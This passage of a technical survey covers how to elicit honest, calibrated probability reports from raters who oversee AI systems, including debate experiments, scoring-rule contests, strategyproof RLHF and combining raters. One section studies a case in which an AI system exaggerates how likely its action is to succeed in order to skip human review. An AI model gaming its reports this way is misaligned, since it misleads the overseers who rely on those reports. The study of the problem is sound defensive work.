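Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Consultancy left it essentially unchanged (51.3% before and 48.8% after) but made people more confident. The gain from debate is encouraging, but 57.6% is far below the 88% found by Khan and colleagues, whose judges had trained for weeks and could rely on verified quotations. The researchers in the newer study also wrote the statements without having experts check them, so some of the answer key could be wrong.

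The confidence scale ran from 0 ("not at all confident") to 100 ("extremely confident"), which isn't a probability scale. Someone with no idea which of two statements is true has a 50% chance of being right but might well report 0. A report of 75 could therefore mean a 75% chance of being right, or three-quarters of the way from 50% to 100%, which is 87.5%. Judges were overconfident on either reading. Pooled across the debate and group discussion conditions, judges who reported 75 or more were right 74% of the time, and those who reported 85 or more were right 75% of the time.

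Carro and colleagues also checked whether people who were less confident at the start learned more from the debate. The less confident people's accuracy rose about 4 points more than that of the confident people, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

All of these experiments present the right and wrong answers as equally likely. This makes the experiments easy to score but unlike everyday use of AI. *Confirmation bias* (2025) studies people who know that an AI system is usually but not always right, and concludes that helping them judge its answers is difficult. A judge in that setting can be calibrated by reporting the system's overall accuracy every time, like the forecaster in the first section who only repeats the base rate. An experiment therefore has to test whether judges can tell the system's wrong answers from its right ones.

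### What verdicts alone would have hidden

If judges had given only verdicts, Michael and colleagues would have reported accuracies between 74% and 84%, all well above chance. The judges' scores were much less impressive, averaging −0.89 in human debate, −1.24 in human consultancy, −1.20 in AI debate and −1.16 in AI consultancy. In three of the four settings, judges would have done better on average by reporting 50% at the start and leaving.

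The time penalty explains only part of this. Without it, the average would be roughly −0.8 in human debate and −1 in the other settings, about what someone would score by always reporting 50%. A judge who picked the right answer 74% of the time and reported 74% confidence in each choice would average −0.83. A judge who gives the right answer a probability of only 1% loses 6.6 points, so confident mistakes wiped out nearly everything the judges had gained by choosing the right answer so often. A developer who trained a model on those probabilities would pass the judges' overconfidence on to it.

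In the Carro experiment, the confidence ratings showed that consultancy was harmful, because it made people surer of their answers while barely changing their accuracy. Verdicts alone would also have made consultancy look merely useless. An oversight method that makes people overconfident is worse than one that leaves them unsure, because people who know they are unsure can ask for help.

Confidence reports also let researchers set aside doubtful judgments. In Khan and colleagues' debates without judge questions, dropping every judgment with confidence below 75% kept 65% of the judgments and raised accuracy from about 88% to 94%. The dropped judgments must therefore have been right about 77% of the time, although the judges had reported only 55% to 70% confidence in them. The judges were substantially underconfident, and a requester who discarded these judgments would lose many good answers.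 The same cut-off of 75 gave only 74% accuracy in the Carro experiment, so a threshold that works for one group of judges and one form can't be carried over to another.

Jain and colleagues, whose study of bonuses for raters was described in an earlier section, did not measure how confident their human raters were. Raters chose among verdicts such as "Accurate" and "Disputed", and the analysis counted "Can't confidently assess" as a mistake, so an unsure rater did better by guessing. The study did measure the confidence of its AI fact-checker, which rated each sentence up to 50 times. Its confidence was the share of those ratings that matched the most common verdict.

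The researchers accepted the AI's verdict when its confidence was above 62% and used the human majority verdict for the other 280 sentences. This raised accuracy from 87.7% for the AI alone to 89.3%. On those 280 sentences, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. If raters had also stated probabilities, the researchers could have tested whether to keep the AI's verdict or ask an expert when people were also close to 50%.

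## When raters gain from something other than accuracy

A proper scoring rule makes honest reporting the best strategy only for raters who want the highest expected score. Some raters also want to beat other raters, bring about a particular decision or shape the model that a developer trains on their answers. Any of these aims can lead them to prefer a false report to an honest one, even under a strictly proper rule.

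### When only the top score wins

A contest can reward raters for exaggerating. Suppose Mia thinks an AI system's answer is 80% likely to be correct, and Tom thinks it is 90% likely. The requester scores both under the quadratic rule and gives one prize to whoever scores higher. If both are honest, Mia wins only when the answer is wrong, which she thinks has a 20% chance. If she reports 95% and Tom is still honest, she wins whenever the answer is correct, which she thinks has an 80% chance. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) uses the same two beliefs to show this problem.

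Lichtendahl and Winkler analysed this kind of two-person contest in 2007. They assumed that each forecaster wants both a good score and a bonus for being the best, and found that caring about rank typically makes reports more extreme. Caring about rank also diverts effort towards predicting what competitors will enter. Andrew Landgraf, who won a 2017 contest to predict college basketball results on the data science site Kaggle, told the organisers that he had modelled his competitors' likely entries as well as the games, then searched for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five.

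Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2024) prove in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* that having many questions in a contest does not guarantee that honesty is the best strategy, although many organisers assume it does. In their counterexample, one forecaster knows the true probabilities and the others know nothing, so the expert's main risk is an unlucky run.

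Suppose the expert is 90% sure of every answer and the other contestants always report 50%. Under the quadratic rule, an expert who reports 90% each time wins only if more than 70% of those answers are right. An expert who reports 70% wins if more than 60% are. With 12 questions, reporting 70% instead of 90% raises the expert's chance of winning from 97.4% to 99.6%. The advantage shrinks as questions are added, but it doesn't disappear. A contest can therefore make weak raters overstate their confidence and strong ones understate it. Monroe and colleagues also show that two contestants will report roughly honestly if both think they can win and are uncertain enough about each other's reports and the outcomes.

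The leaderboard that Michael and colleagues used for their debate judges could have created similar pressures.

### Prize draws that keep raters honest

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest can give raters a strict incentive to be honest if the reports and outcomes alone determine the winner. The requester must therefore choose the winner partly at random. Giving raters lottery tickets in proportion to their scores doesn't work, because each rater's chance of winning is then their own score divided by everyone's total, which distorts the incentive in the same way as the skill scores described earlier.

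Their solution is to subtract instead. With *n* raters and scores between 0 and 1, each rater wins with probability

1/*n* + (1/*n*) × (own score − average score of the others).

These probabilities always add up to 1, and an honest report gives each rater the best chance of winning. The table shows Mia's own estimate of her chance of winning if Tom reports 90%.

| Mia's report | Highest score wins | Tickets in proportion to scores | Subtraction lottery |
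|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 20% | **52.9%** | 50.0% |
| 80% (honest) | 20% | 52.5% | **50.5%** |
| 95% | **80%** | 46.9% | 49.4% |

The lottery encourages honest reports, but the prize often goes to someone other than the best rater. With *n* raters, no one's chance of winning can exceed 2/*n*, so even a perfect rater among 100 has at most a 2% chance. When there are many questions, Witkowski and colleagues propose holding a separate lottery for each one and giving the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. If the outcomes are independent, the most accurate rater becomes almost certain to win as questions are added, but this can take many questions. If one of two raters has an average score 0.1 higher, which is a large gap, that rater wins 55% of the lotteries and needs about 270 questions for a 95% chance of the prize.

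The version with separate lotteries also requires raters to believe that one question tells them nothing about the others, and a rater who suspects they have misunderstood the instructions won't believe this.

Most requesters can avoid the problem by paying each rater for their own score. A quadratic bonus of up to $10 for each of 100 raters gives them the same incentive as a $1,000 prize under the single-question lottery, and it costs no more in total. If the requester wants to give raters feedback, a private calibration record is safer than a public ranking.

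### Reports that trigger a decision

Raters may also care about what the requester does with a report. Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, describes a mayor who will hold a ceremony in the park, or rent a banquet hall instead if rain looks likely. The weather forecaster she consults is related to the hall's owner and benefits if she rents it.

Suppose the mayor rents the hall if the forecaster reports at least a 50% chance of rain. She pays the forecaster up to $1 under the quadratic rule, and the rental is worth 10 cents to him. A forecaster who believes the chance is *p* but reports 50% loses (0.5 − *p*)² dollars on average. That is less than 10 cents for any belief between about 18% and 50%, so a forecaster with a belief in that range will report 50%.

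Boutilier restores the incentive for honesty by reducing the payment by whatever the forecaster gains from the decision. Here, the mayor deducts the forecaster's 10-cent gain whenever she rents the hall. Boutilier proves that every payment that makes honesty optimal in this setting is a proper score minus the forecaster's benefit from the decision. The forecaster doesn't need to know the mayor's threshold in advance, only that she will make the deduction. But a forecaster who expects her to rent the hall anyway might refuse to take part, so she may have to raise the basic payment.

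The mayor must also know what the decision is worth to the forecaster. If she deducts 9 cents instead of 10, the forecaster can still gain a cent by changing her decision, enough to justify a misreport of up to 10 points. The damage is limited because this affects only beliefs near the threshold, where the mayor is almost indifferent between the park and the hall. Keeping the threshold secret weakens the incentive to lie but doesn't remove it, since the forecaster can guess it. It is simpler to ask someone with no stake in the decision.

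### When the decision determines which answer is revealed

A rater with no stake in the decision can still have a reason to manipulate it. Suppose a developer has two proposed fixes for a bug, deploys the one that a rater considers more likely to work, and scores only the forecast for that fix. The rater thinks fix A has a 50% chance of working and fix B a 10% chance. Under the quadratic rule, an honest forecast earns 0.75 on average for A and 0.91 for B, because B's failure is easier to predict. The rater can therefore expect to earn more by claiming that A has a 5% chance, so that the developer deploys B.

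Othman and Sandholm identified this problem in decision markets, where several people revise a shared forecast and the organiser acts on the result. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) explains that if the organiser always picks the option with the best forecast, changing the scoring rule can't guarantee honesty. *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021) restates a 2011 theorem by Chen and colleagues that a decision market can be strictly proper only if the organiser randomises the choice and gives every option some chance of being chosen. The same paper finds that, under further conditions, a fixed decision rule can work when raters report simultaneously, without seeing the reports they will be judged against.

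In the example, the developer could deploy the higher-rated fix 95% of the time and the lower-rated fix 5% of the time, then divide the deployed fix's score by its probability of being chosen. Each forecast then contributes its full score on average, whichever fix the rater favours. But the developer deploys the apparently worse fix one time in 20, and a $1 score on that fix becomes a $20 payment.

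A simpler arrangement separates scoring from deciding. The developer sets aside a small random share of bugs, tosses a coin to choose the fix for each, and pays the rater by score only on those. For the other bugs, the developer uses the rater's reports to choose the fix but pays nothing for their accuracy. The rater has to report before learning which bugs are scored, and has to trust that the coin toss is real. If the developer can safely test both fixes before deployment, it doesn't need to randomise.

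### Setting the bar to allow for exaggeration

In *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, Lovén and Tarkoma (2026) ask what a requester can do when they can't change the payment to offset the rater's interest in the decision. Their main example is an AI system that reports how likely an action is to succeed and has an incentive to get permission to carry it out without human review. Their analysis also applies to a person who wants approval for a project.

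Suppose a successful project is worth 4 to the requester, a failed one is worth −6, and sending a project for review is worth 0. The requester therefore wants to approve projects with more than a 60% chance of success. The rater receives a quadratic score, plus an extra 0.04 in the same units if the project is approved.

If the requester approves every report of at least 60%, and approval is worth 0.04 to the rater, anyone whose belief is between 40% and 60% will claim 60%, because exaggerating by less than 20 points loses them less than 0.04. Lovén and Tarkoma's solution is to raise the approval threshold until someone whose belief is exactly at the requester's true threshold gains nothing by exaggerating. If the true threshold is 60%, the approval threshold should be 80%, because someone who believes 60% and claims 80% loses (0.8 − 0.6)² = 0.04, exactly what approval is worth.

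| Rater's belief | Cost of reporting at least 80% | Best report | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.09 | 50% | Rejected |
| 60% | 0.04 | 60% or 80% | Indifferent |
| 65% | 0.0225 | 80% | Approved |
| 75% | 0.0025 | 80% | Approved |
| 90% | 0 | 90% | Approved |

The requester approves the same projects they would if they could see everyone's beliefs, apart from the tie at 60%. The bar works for any distribution of beliefs. Other strictly proper rules also have such a bar, if approval isn't worth too much. Under the logarithmic rule, with natural logarithms and the same numbers, the bar is about 73%.

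Instead of using a sharp cut-off, the requester could raise the chance of approval steadily from zero for reports of 70% to 100% for reports of 80%. A gentler slope would fail, because some people whose belief is just above 60% would no longer find it worthwhile to report the full 80%.

This method leads to good decisions, but the reports are inaccurate. Everyone with a belief between 60% and 80% reports 80%, so a doctor or insurer who uses that number as a probability will be misled. If other people will use the reports, the requester should try to restore honest reporting, for example by charging exactly 0.04 for approval and lowering the approval threshold to 60%. Lovén and Tarkoma show that such a charge, which is another form of Boutilier's deduction, leads to the same approvals with honest reports.

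The model makes several demanding assumptions:

- The requester knows how much the rater values approval relative to the score. If approval is worth 0.0625 instead of 0.04, an 80% bar approves everyone above 55%. If it is worth 0.01, the bar rejects people with beliefs between 60% and 70%.
- The requester announces the approval rule first and sticks to it.
- The rater chooses the best report exactly, although the experiments described earlier suggest that people respond unevenly to small differences in expected pay.
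- The decision happens once, and the rater's private information is a single probability of success or failure.
- The requester can score the report even after withholding approval, which requires finding out whether a rejected project would have succeeded.

Approval can also be too valuable for any bar to work. If the quadratic score pays at most $1, someone who believes 60% expects to lose only 16 cents by claiming 100%, so no bar will deter them when approval is worth more than that. Many approvals are worth far more. The requester can still separate the two groups by approving only some of the people who report 100%. If approval is worth 32 cents, approving half of them at random works, but the requester loses half of the good projects.

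A requester who has another way to decide can also reduce exaggeration by using only some of the reports. Suppose the requester uses the report to decide a quarter of cases, chosen at random after the rater has reported, and sends the rest to an independent reviewer who never sees it. The report's influence on approval is then worth 0.01 to the rater instead of 0.04, so the requester can lower the bar from 80% to 70%.

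### Raters who want to steer the trained model

In the examples so far, lying at least lowers a rater's expected score. Comparisons of AI responses often have no true answer to score against, so a rater who misstates a preference loses nothing. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) models raters who care how the trained AI will behave. Each rater gives a weight to every feature of a response. The developer estimates those weights from the rater's choices, aiming to find the behaviour that raters value most on average.

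One of their examples has two raters and two features, which we can call detail and warmth. Style A has 0.5 units of each, while style B has 0.75 units of detail and no warmth. Rater 1 cares only about detail and rater 2 only about warmth.

| | Value of style A | Value of style B |
|---|---|---|
| Rater 1, honest | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Rater 2, honest | 0.5 | 0 |
| Average, both honest | **0.5** | 0.375 |
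| Rater 1, pretending to dislike warmth | 0 | 0.75 |
| Average with the false report | 0.25 | **0.375** |

Rater 1 can create this impression by repeatedly choosing cold responses over warm ones. The developer then trains the model to use style B, which raises rater 1's benefit from 0.5 to 0.75 but lowers the true average from 0.5 to 0.375.

Kleine Buening and colleagues show that raters can manipulate two existing methods for learning from people with different preferences. For one of the methods, they construct a case in which a single dishonest rater reduces the average benefit almost to zero, although a near-optimal policy is available. The rater claims a strong preference about a feature that nobody, including the rater, cares about.

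Preventing manipulation completely can be just as harmful. A method is "strategyproof" if no rater can ever gain by misreporting. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with *k* raters, any such method achieves at most 1/*k* of the best possible average benefit in the worst case. For ten raters that is 10%, and collecting more comparisons doesn't help. The proof uses a classic result from voting theory that strategyproof rules must either follow one fixed voter or choose between two fixed options (or pick at random among such rules). One voter's favourite may be terrible for everyone else, and both fixed options may be bad. The loss could be much smaller when raters mostly agree.

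Their compromise is to estimate each rater's weights separately and take the median for each feature. Suppose five raters' weights for warmth are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. If the last rater reports 50 instead, the average rises from 3 to 12, but the median stays at 3. The method also allows for estimation error by choosing the policy that does best under the least favourable plausible medians.

Raters can still gain a little by lying, because the estimates are imperfect. The limit on that gain shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons per rater, so quadrupling the comparisons halves it. The comparisons must also cover the full range of behaviour that a false report might produce. Adding raters brings the median closer to the average under the paper's assumptions, but also increases the possible harm from estimation errors. If the number of raters doubles, offsetting that increase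 requires up to four times as many comparisons from each.

These guarantees assume that the developer can adjust every feature independently, which is doubtful for language models because, for example, a more detailed answer is usually longer. The median can also stay far from the average if a minority has unusually strong preferences, and those may be the people the developer most needs to hear from.

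Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, study two strategyproof alternatives, setting aside how to estimate preferences from noisy choices. The first is to hold a separate vote on each choice the model will face. Every vote counts equally however strong the preference, so raters gain nothing by exaggerating, but a slight preference among six people outweighs a strong one among four. The second is to pick one rater at random and follow that rater's preferences. In the detail-and-warmth example, this gives an average benefit of about 0.44, compared with 0.5 for the best style, and neither rater gains by lying.

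A developer who trains on anonymous comparisons can't use the median method, because it requires knowing which answers came from the same rater. Recording a pseudonymous ID with each comparison makes the method possible and lets the developer check how much leaving out one rater changes the trained model. Ordinary crowdworkers probably have little reason to steer a model, so these precautions matter most when a developer invites companies, campaigners or other interested groups to help shape the model's behaviour.

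## Checking, correcting and combining the reports

Recording who gave each report, and when, also lets a requester check raters individually. The basic check applies the level-by-level comparison from the first section to a rater's gold questions. The Brier score summarizes a rater's record in one number, but comparing raters by their scores can be misleading when they have judged different items.

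### Splitting the Brier score

Suppose Nina and Omar each review 100 programs and report how likely each one is to work. Nina's batch contains 50 programs that work, and Omar's contains 90.

| Rater | Report | Programs | Working | Share working |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nina | 10% | 40 | 10 | 25% |
| Nina | 50% | 20 | 10 | 50% |
| Nina | 90% | 40 | 30 | 75% |
| Omar | 90% | 100 | 90 | 90% |

Omar's Brier score is 0.090 and Nina's is 0.218, so Omar looks far better, although he could have reported 90% every time without opening a file. A split that the meteorologist Allan Murphy published in 1973 shows what went wrong. Let *n*ₖ be the number of reports at probability *r*ₖ, *f*ₖ the share of those that came true, *f* the overall share and *N* the total number of reports. The Brier score is then calibration minus resolution plus a base-rate term:

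- calibration is Σ *n*ₖ(*r*ₖ − *f*ₖ)²/*N*, and lower is better;
- resolution is Σ *n*ₖ(*f*ₖ − *f*)²/*N*, which is high when the rater has separated likely items from unlikely ones;
- the base-rate term is *f*(1 − *f*), the score of someone who always reports the overall share.

| Rater | Calibration | Resolution | Base-rate term | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nina | 0.018 | 0.050 | 0.250 | 0.218 |
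| Omar | 0 | 0 | 0.090 | 0.090 |

Omar's whole advantage comes from an easier batch. Nina's reports are informative, and reading her 10% as 25% and her 90% as 75% would lower her score to 0.200. The refinement score from the first section is the base-rate term minus resolution. *Training Negatives Still Matter After Calibrating Answerability Readouts* (2026) compares such terms only within a dataset, because base rates differ between datasets.

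If raters can type any number from 0 to 100, few reports have the same value. When every report is different, each "share" is either 0% or 100%, and the calibration term equals the whole Brier score, which makes the split useless. Requesters therefore usually sort reports into bands. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) points out that the split is then exact only for the banded reports, and moving the band edges can change the result.

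*Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan, 2020) sets the bands from the data. The method sorts the reports from lowest to highest and assigns 1 to each event that happened and 0 to each one that didn't. Wherever these numbers fall from one report to the next, it replaces the out-of-order group with its average, and it repeats this until they never fall. For reports of 20%, 35%, 60%, 70% and 90% with outcomes 0, 1, 0, 1 and 1, the result is 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1. Plotted against the reports, these numbers form a calibration curve. The curve can mislead when the sample is small. In this example, it maps a report of 70% to certainty on the basis of one item.

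### How many gold questions a check needs

Even a perfectly calibrated rater won't always be right on exactly 90% of the answers they give at 90%. Over *n* such answers, the share they get right has a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1/*n*) and falls within two standard errors of 90% about 95% of the time. With 50 answers, two standard errors is about 8 percentage points, so a rater who got 84% of them right may be perfectly calibrated.

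| Reports at one level | Margin at 90% | Margin at 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | ±8 points | ±13 points |
| 100 | ±6 points | ±9 points |
| 200 | ±4 points | ±6 points |
| 500 | ±3 points | ±4 points |

These reports are all at a single level. If a rater says 90% on one question in five, collecting 50 such reports takes 250 gold questions. If one item in ten is gold, the rater has to do 2,500 items.

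Suppose a rater has made 100 reports at 90%, and the requester flags the rater if 83 or fewer are right. The test would flag a calibrated rater about 2% of the time, and a rater whose true rate is 80% about 81% of the time. It works reasonably well for one rater, but a requester who runs it on 200 calibrated raters should expect to flag about four of them wrongly.

Tests of the whole curve need even more data. Hanea and Nane (2019), in *Calibrating experts’ probabilistic assessments for improved probabilistic predictions*, examined Roger Cooke's test, which compares stated and actual frequencies in ten bands. As a rule of thumb, every band should have at least four expected events and four expected non-events, which takes at least 288 questions, spread across the bands in the right proportions. Hanea and Nane think most studies can only ask tens of questions. In their data from a geopolitical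 forecasting tournament, one participant with 15 answers scored above 0.93 out of 1 on three versions of the test even though the actual frequencies matched the bands badly, because almost any record with so few answers is compatible with good calibration.

For an individual rater, estimating a single number, such as average confidence minus accuracy, is more realistic than estimating a full calibration curve. With 100 gold questions and accuracy near 75%, chance moves that difference by about 8 percentage points either way. The full curve is best estimated for the whole group, which has enough reports at each confidence level.

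### Signs of trouble

Some problems show up in the reports before any answers are known:

- A heap at 50% can mean that the rater doesn't know, didn't look or is playing safe, since payoff displays can pull reports toward 50%. If others answer the same items confidently and correctly, and this rater spent two seconds on each, lack of effort is the likeliest explanation.
- A heap at 100% is fine if nearly all of those answers turn out right. If one in 20 is wrong, the rater should have been saying 95%.
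- Round numbers are mostly harmless. Rounding honest beliefs to the nearest 10% raises the Brier score by less than 0.001 on average. But a rater who uses only 0%, 50% and 100% is treating the form as if it had three options, and rounding 96% up to 100% can be very costly under the logarithmic score.

The quality of a rater's answers can also drift during a session. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) followed individual workers through the CIFAR-10H image-labelling task. One was almost perfect for about 120 images and then became much worse, failing four of ten attention checks. Another passed eight of ten but still declined in the second half before partly recovering. The researchers picked these workers because their performance drifted, so the examples don't show how common drift is.

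Long runs of identical answers are a second warning sign. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), three people labelled seven batches of text. Their average run grew from 1.4–1.5 labels in the training batch to 1.7–1.9 in the last two batches. Two of the three produced more runs of five or more labels from the fifth batch on, when agreement fell most steeply. Similar items placed next to each other also produce runs, so this check works best when the items are in random order.

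Hidden repeats help separate drift from ordinary inconsistency. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) repeated 80 items for each of two people labelling a figure of speech in research papers. One kept the same label on 61 and the other on 67. The first person's changes into and out of the label "annoying" nearly balanced, which suggests noise. The second person's use of "annoying" on items from 2026 papers rose from 5.6% to 10.0% between two batches labelled on different days but stayed flat within each batch, so a check within batches alone would have missed the change.

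Gold questions spread evenly through a session allow a direct test of whether calibration changes during the session, but the test is not very sensitive for a single rater. The difference in accuracy between two blocks of 50 reports at 90% has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. Pooling many raters makes the test much more sensitive.

Drift does the most harm if raters drift in the same direction. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that people who compare AI responses under prolonged stress may come to prefer unconditionally validating ones. They propose a way to test this but have no data from raters, and their figures are only illustrations. If strain affects 20% of comparisons and raises the chance of choosing the validating response by 15 percentage points in those comparisons, the average chance rises by 3 points, and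 collecting more comparisons under the same conditions won't remove the shift.

A shift from 50% to 53% changes the gap between the two responses' rewards by only 0.12, but training can amplify this change. The usual method rewards the model for high scores and penalises it for moving away from its starting point. In the idealised version of this method, with a penalty weight of 0.1, the shift would multiply the odds of the validating response by about 3.3.

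Shared conditions also reduce the amount of information in a dataset. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that 1,000 raters working in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 between answers within a group, provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. Nobody has measured that correlation among raters who compare AI responses. Requesters who keep timestamps, rater IDs and records of earlier assignments could measure it.

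### Correcting individual reports

When a rater is reliably overconfident, the requester can read their reports through a recalibration curve. Stinson and colleagues, whose participants judged general-knowledge claims, used a curve with two settings per person. It works on log-odds, the logarithm of *r*/(1 − *r*):

corrected log-odds = (reported log-odds)/*c* − *b*.

The setting *c* measures how much the rater inflates the evidence, and *b* a general lean towards "true". With *c* = 2 and *b* = 0, the correction takes the square root of the odds:

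| Reported | 50% | 60% | 80% | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected | 50% | 55% | 67% | 75% | 91% |

A curve with only two settings needs far fewer gold questions than a free curve, so it suits individual raters. The sorting-and-averaging method above can follow any rising shape and is better for large groups. With either method, the requester should fit the curve on some gold questions and test it on others. The requester should also calculate pay from the original reports, because a rater paid on corrected reports would do best to exaggerate just enough to undo the correction.

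Without an answer key, the only available standard is other raters. Wu and colleagues, who trained classifiers on tweets about vaccines and articles debunking disinformation, corrected each rater's confidence in two steps of Bayesian updating:

1. Start from equal probabilities for all categories and update on the stated confidence. With four categories, a stated 90% becomes 0.9/(0.9 + 0.1 × 3), or 75%.
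2. Update again on the rater's record of agreement. This uses how often the rater gives a label when someone else on the item also gives it, and how often when nobody else does.

The 75% rises to 96% if those two rates are 80% and 10%, but only to 83% if they are 50% and 30%. If there are fewer than three cases to count, the method keeps the earlier figure.

On the vaccine tweets, the correction raised macro-F1 from 74.5 to 75.2 and lowered calibration error from 0.106 to 0.099. On the disinformation articles, it lowered macro-F1 from 71.1 to 70.4 and raised calibration error from 0.096 to 0.118. Wu and colleagues attribute the second result to having ten categories and too little overlap between raters. The first step may also have contributed, because with ten categories it turns a stated 90% into 50%, which is too low if the rater had already allowed for the number of categories. All these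 differences are small, given how much scores varied between test runs.

A deeper weakness is that raters are judged by their agreement with each other. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that poor raters who agree will look reliable. An expert who sees what the others miss is penalized, as under peer prediction. The paper's experiment couldn't reveal this problem, because the test items were mainly ones on which raters had agreed with high confidence. Even a few dozen expert answers would help check whether agreement tracks accuracy in a particular project.

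### Combining several raters

Suppose three raters report probabilities of 60%, 70% and 95% that an AI system's answer is correct, and about half of such answers are correct. The third rater has done worst on past gold questions and is overconfident, with *c* = 2.

| Method | Combined probability |
|---|---|
| Plain average | 75% |
| Average of log-odds | 80% |
| Average of log-odds, multiplied by 1.5 | 89% |
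| Sum of log-odds | 98.5% |
| Average weighted 40/40/20 by past performance | 71% |
| Average of log-odds after correcting the third rater | 71% |

The right choice depends mainly on how much evidence the raters share. If three raters all report 70% after reading the same argument, together they know no more than one of them does, and the answer should stay at 70%. If each has found separate evidence, the odds multiply, and the answer should be about 93%. Averaging the log-odds fits the first case and summing them fits the second. When the evidence is partly shared, the average can be multiplied by a number between 1 and 3, which moves the answer toward 0% or 100%, but less far than the sum would. The 1.5 in the table amounts to counting the three raters as one and a half independent ones.

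Combining reports by their log-odds gives extreme reports a lot of influence. One rater at 99% outweighs eleven at 40%, and a single report of 100% would determine the result by itself, so the form or the analysis has to limit how extreme a report can be.

In the Stinson experiment, every participant rated every claim, which allowed an unusually thorough comparison.

| Method | Accuracy with many ratings per claim |
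|---|---|
| Plain average | 75% |
| Average of log-odds | 77% |
| Average of log-odds, each person corrected | 82% |
| Statistical model of each person, no answer key | 83% |

Correcting everyone with the same curve did not improve accuracy. This is almost inevitable, because dividing all the log-odds by the same number can't move their average across 50%. Correcting each rater separately helps because it also weights the raters. Someone whose ratings are unrelated to the truth ends up with corrected log-odds near zero, and so has almost no influence on the average.

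The model in the last row estimates which claims are true, then estimates how each person rates true and false claims, uses those estimates to improve the first ones, and repeats. It can learn to reverse the ratings of a person who is consistently wrong. But it needs many ratings from each person, and like other methods without an answer key, it can treat people as accurate when they make the same mistake. The individual correction used 600 claims with known answers, more than most requesters will have.

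Both averages were underconfident, and the sum was highly overconfident. Fitting the same two-setting curve to the combined probabilities, using about 100 claims with known answers, largely fixed this on new claims. A value of *c* below 1 moves an underconfident average closer to 0 or 1, and fitting the curve lets the requester estimate how far to move it.

Stinson and colleagues also assigned participants to seven kinds of feedback. Three used imaginary coins to reward honest, overconfident or underconfident ratings. They found no significant effect of feedback on confidence or accuracy, and differences between people were larger than those between conditions. Real money might have had a larger effect.

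Weighting raters by past performance has long been used in expert elicitation, and Cooke's method is the best-known version. Its weights are only as reliable as the scores they are based on, and in Hanea and Nane's study those scores were unstable below about 25 questions. Equal weights are therefore safer until raters have answered many more questions than that. A sensible default is to average the raters' log-odds and recalibrate the result on whatever gold questions exist.

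### Training classifiers on imperfect soft labels

Some miscalibration will survive any correction. De Vries and Thierens (2024) tested how much it matters in *Learning with Confidence*. They built artificial labels from 17 public datasets so that they knew the true probabilities, then made the labels too high, too low, too extreme or too moderate. At the strongest setting, a true probability of 75% typically became 90% when labels were too extreme and 60% when they were too moderate.

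Under all four distortions, groups of classifiers trained on the full soft labels still ranked items more accurately than those trained on only the most probable label. Random noise was more damaging, and heavy noise removed the advantage of soft labels when the labels had contained little uncertainty to begin with. In a simpler simulation, soft labels with errors of about 10 points beat perfect single labels only with about 50 examples or fewer. Discarding the least certain examples brought no improvement on average, so requesters have little reason to discard doubtful reports.

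The same study used 717 real urine cultures that medical experts had labelled for infection, with a confidence score for each label. Classifiers trained on soft labels predicted the experts' verdicts about as well as those trained on single labels, and predicted the experts' confidence more accurately. The second result follows partly from the test's design, since the experts' own confidence was the standard. The classifiers were simple, such as decision trees, so the findings may not carry over to language models.

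Later papers disagree about how much soft labels help. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues that a model which outputs probabilities should learn from probabilities. *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (2026) tested this on comments graded for the severity of cyberbullying, comparing a model trained on label distributions with an otherwise identical model trained on single labels. When both had the same calibration step and were tested against a single held-out label, the model trained on distributions had a slightly worse Brier score in all ten test runs. Recalibrating an ordinary classifier may therefore be enough if the aim is to predict one more rater's answer.

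A system can also use raters' disagreement to decide when not to answer. Khurana, Nalisnick and colleagues (2024), in *CROWD-CALIBRATOR*, trained one model on majority labels and a second, smaller one to predict how a crowd would split. The system abstains when the two models' predictions differ too much, and in most versions also when the first model's confidence is low. On 312 test items about whether one sentence follows from another, the best version could answer 36% of items at 90% accuracy, compared with 8% when abstention was based on the model's own confidence. For hate speech, the system had no clear advantage on the original test set but did better on three unfamiliar ones.

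The method needs some items with about 100 labels each, or individual raters who have each given more than 2,000 labels. With only one to five labels per item, training directly on soft labels was a poor substitute. At 95% accuracy, the soft-label model could answer 32% of the hate speech items, compared with 48% for the model trained on majority votes.

### Reward models that learn from degrees of preference

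Reward models can learn from graded comparisons too, but developers often discard the grades. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (2024) notes that raters for Meta's Llama 3 chose among four strengths of preference, from "marginally better" to "significantly better". Meta then trained only on comparisons with the top two grades and treated those grades as the same. The paper instead treats each grade as a probability that one response is better. It assumes that raters' grades are right on average, which would be false if raters were overconfident.

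*Beyond Binary Preferences* treats the grades as ordered steps and learns from the data how large a difference in reward separates "slightly better" from "significantly better", instead of assigning a probability to each phrase by hand. Its predictions fall within one step of the rater's grade about 85% of the time, though this is a lenient test. Fang and colleagues use the share of raters who preferred a response as its label, so seven votes out of ten become 0.7.

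A model can also learn those shares from single votes. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) trains automated judges with the quadratic and logarithmic rules as rewards. Because both rules are strictly proper, a judge that sees one vote per prompt still does best on average by reporting the true share. The researchers could therefore spend the same labelling budget on 50,000 prompts with one vote each or 5,000 with ten. The votes came from the model Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method works with votes from people.

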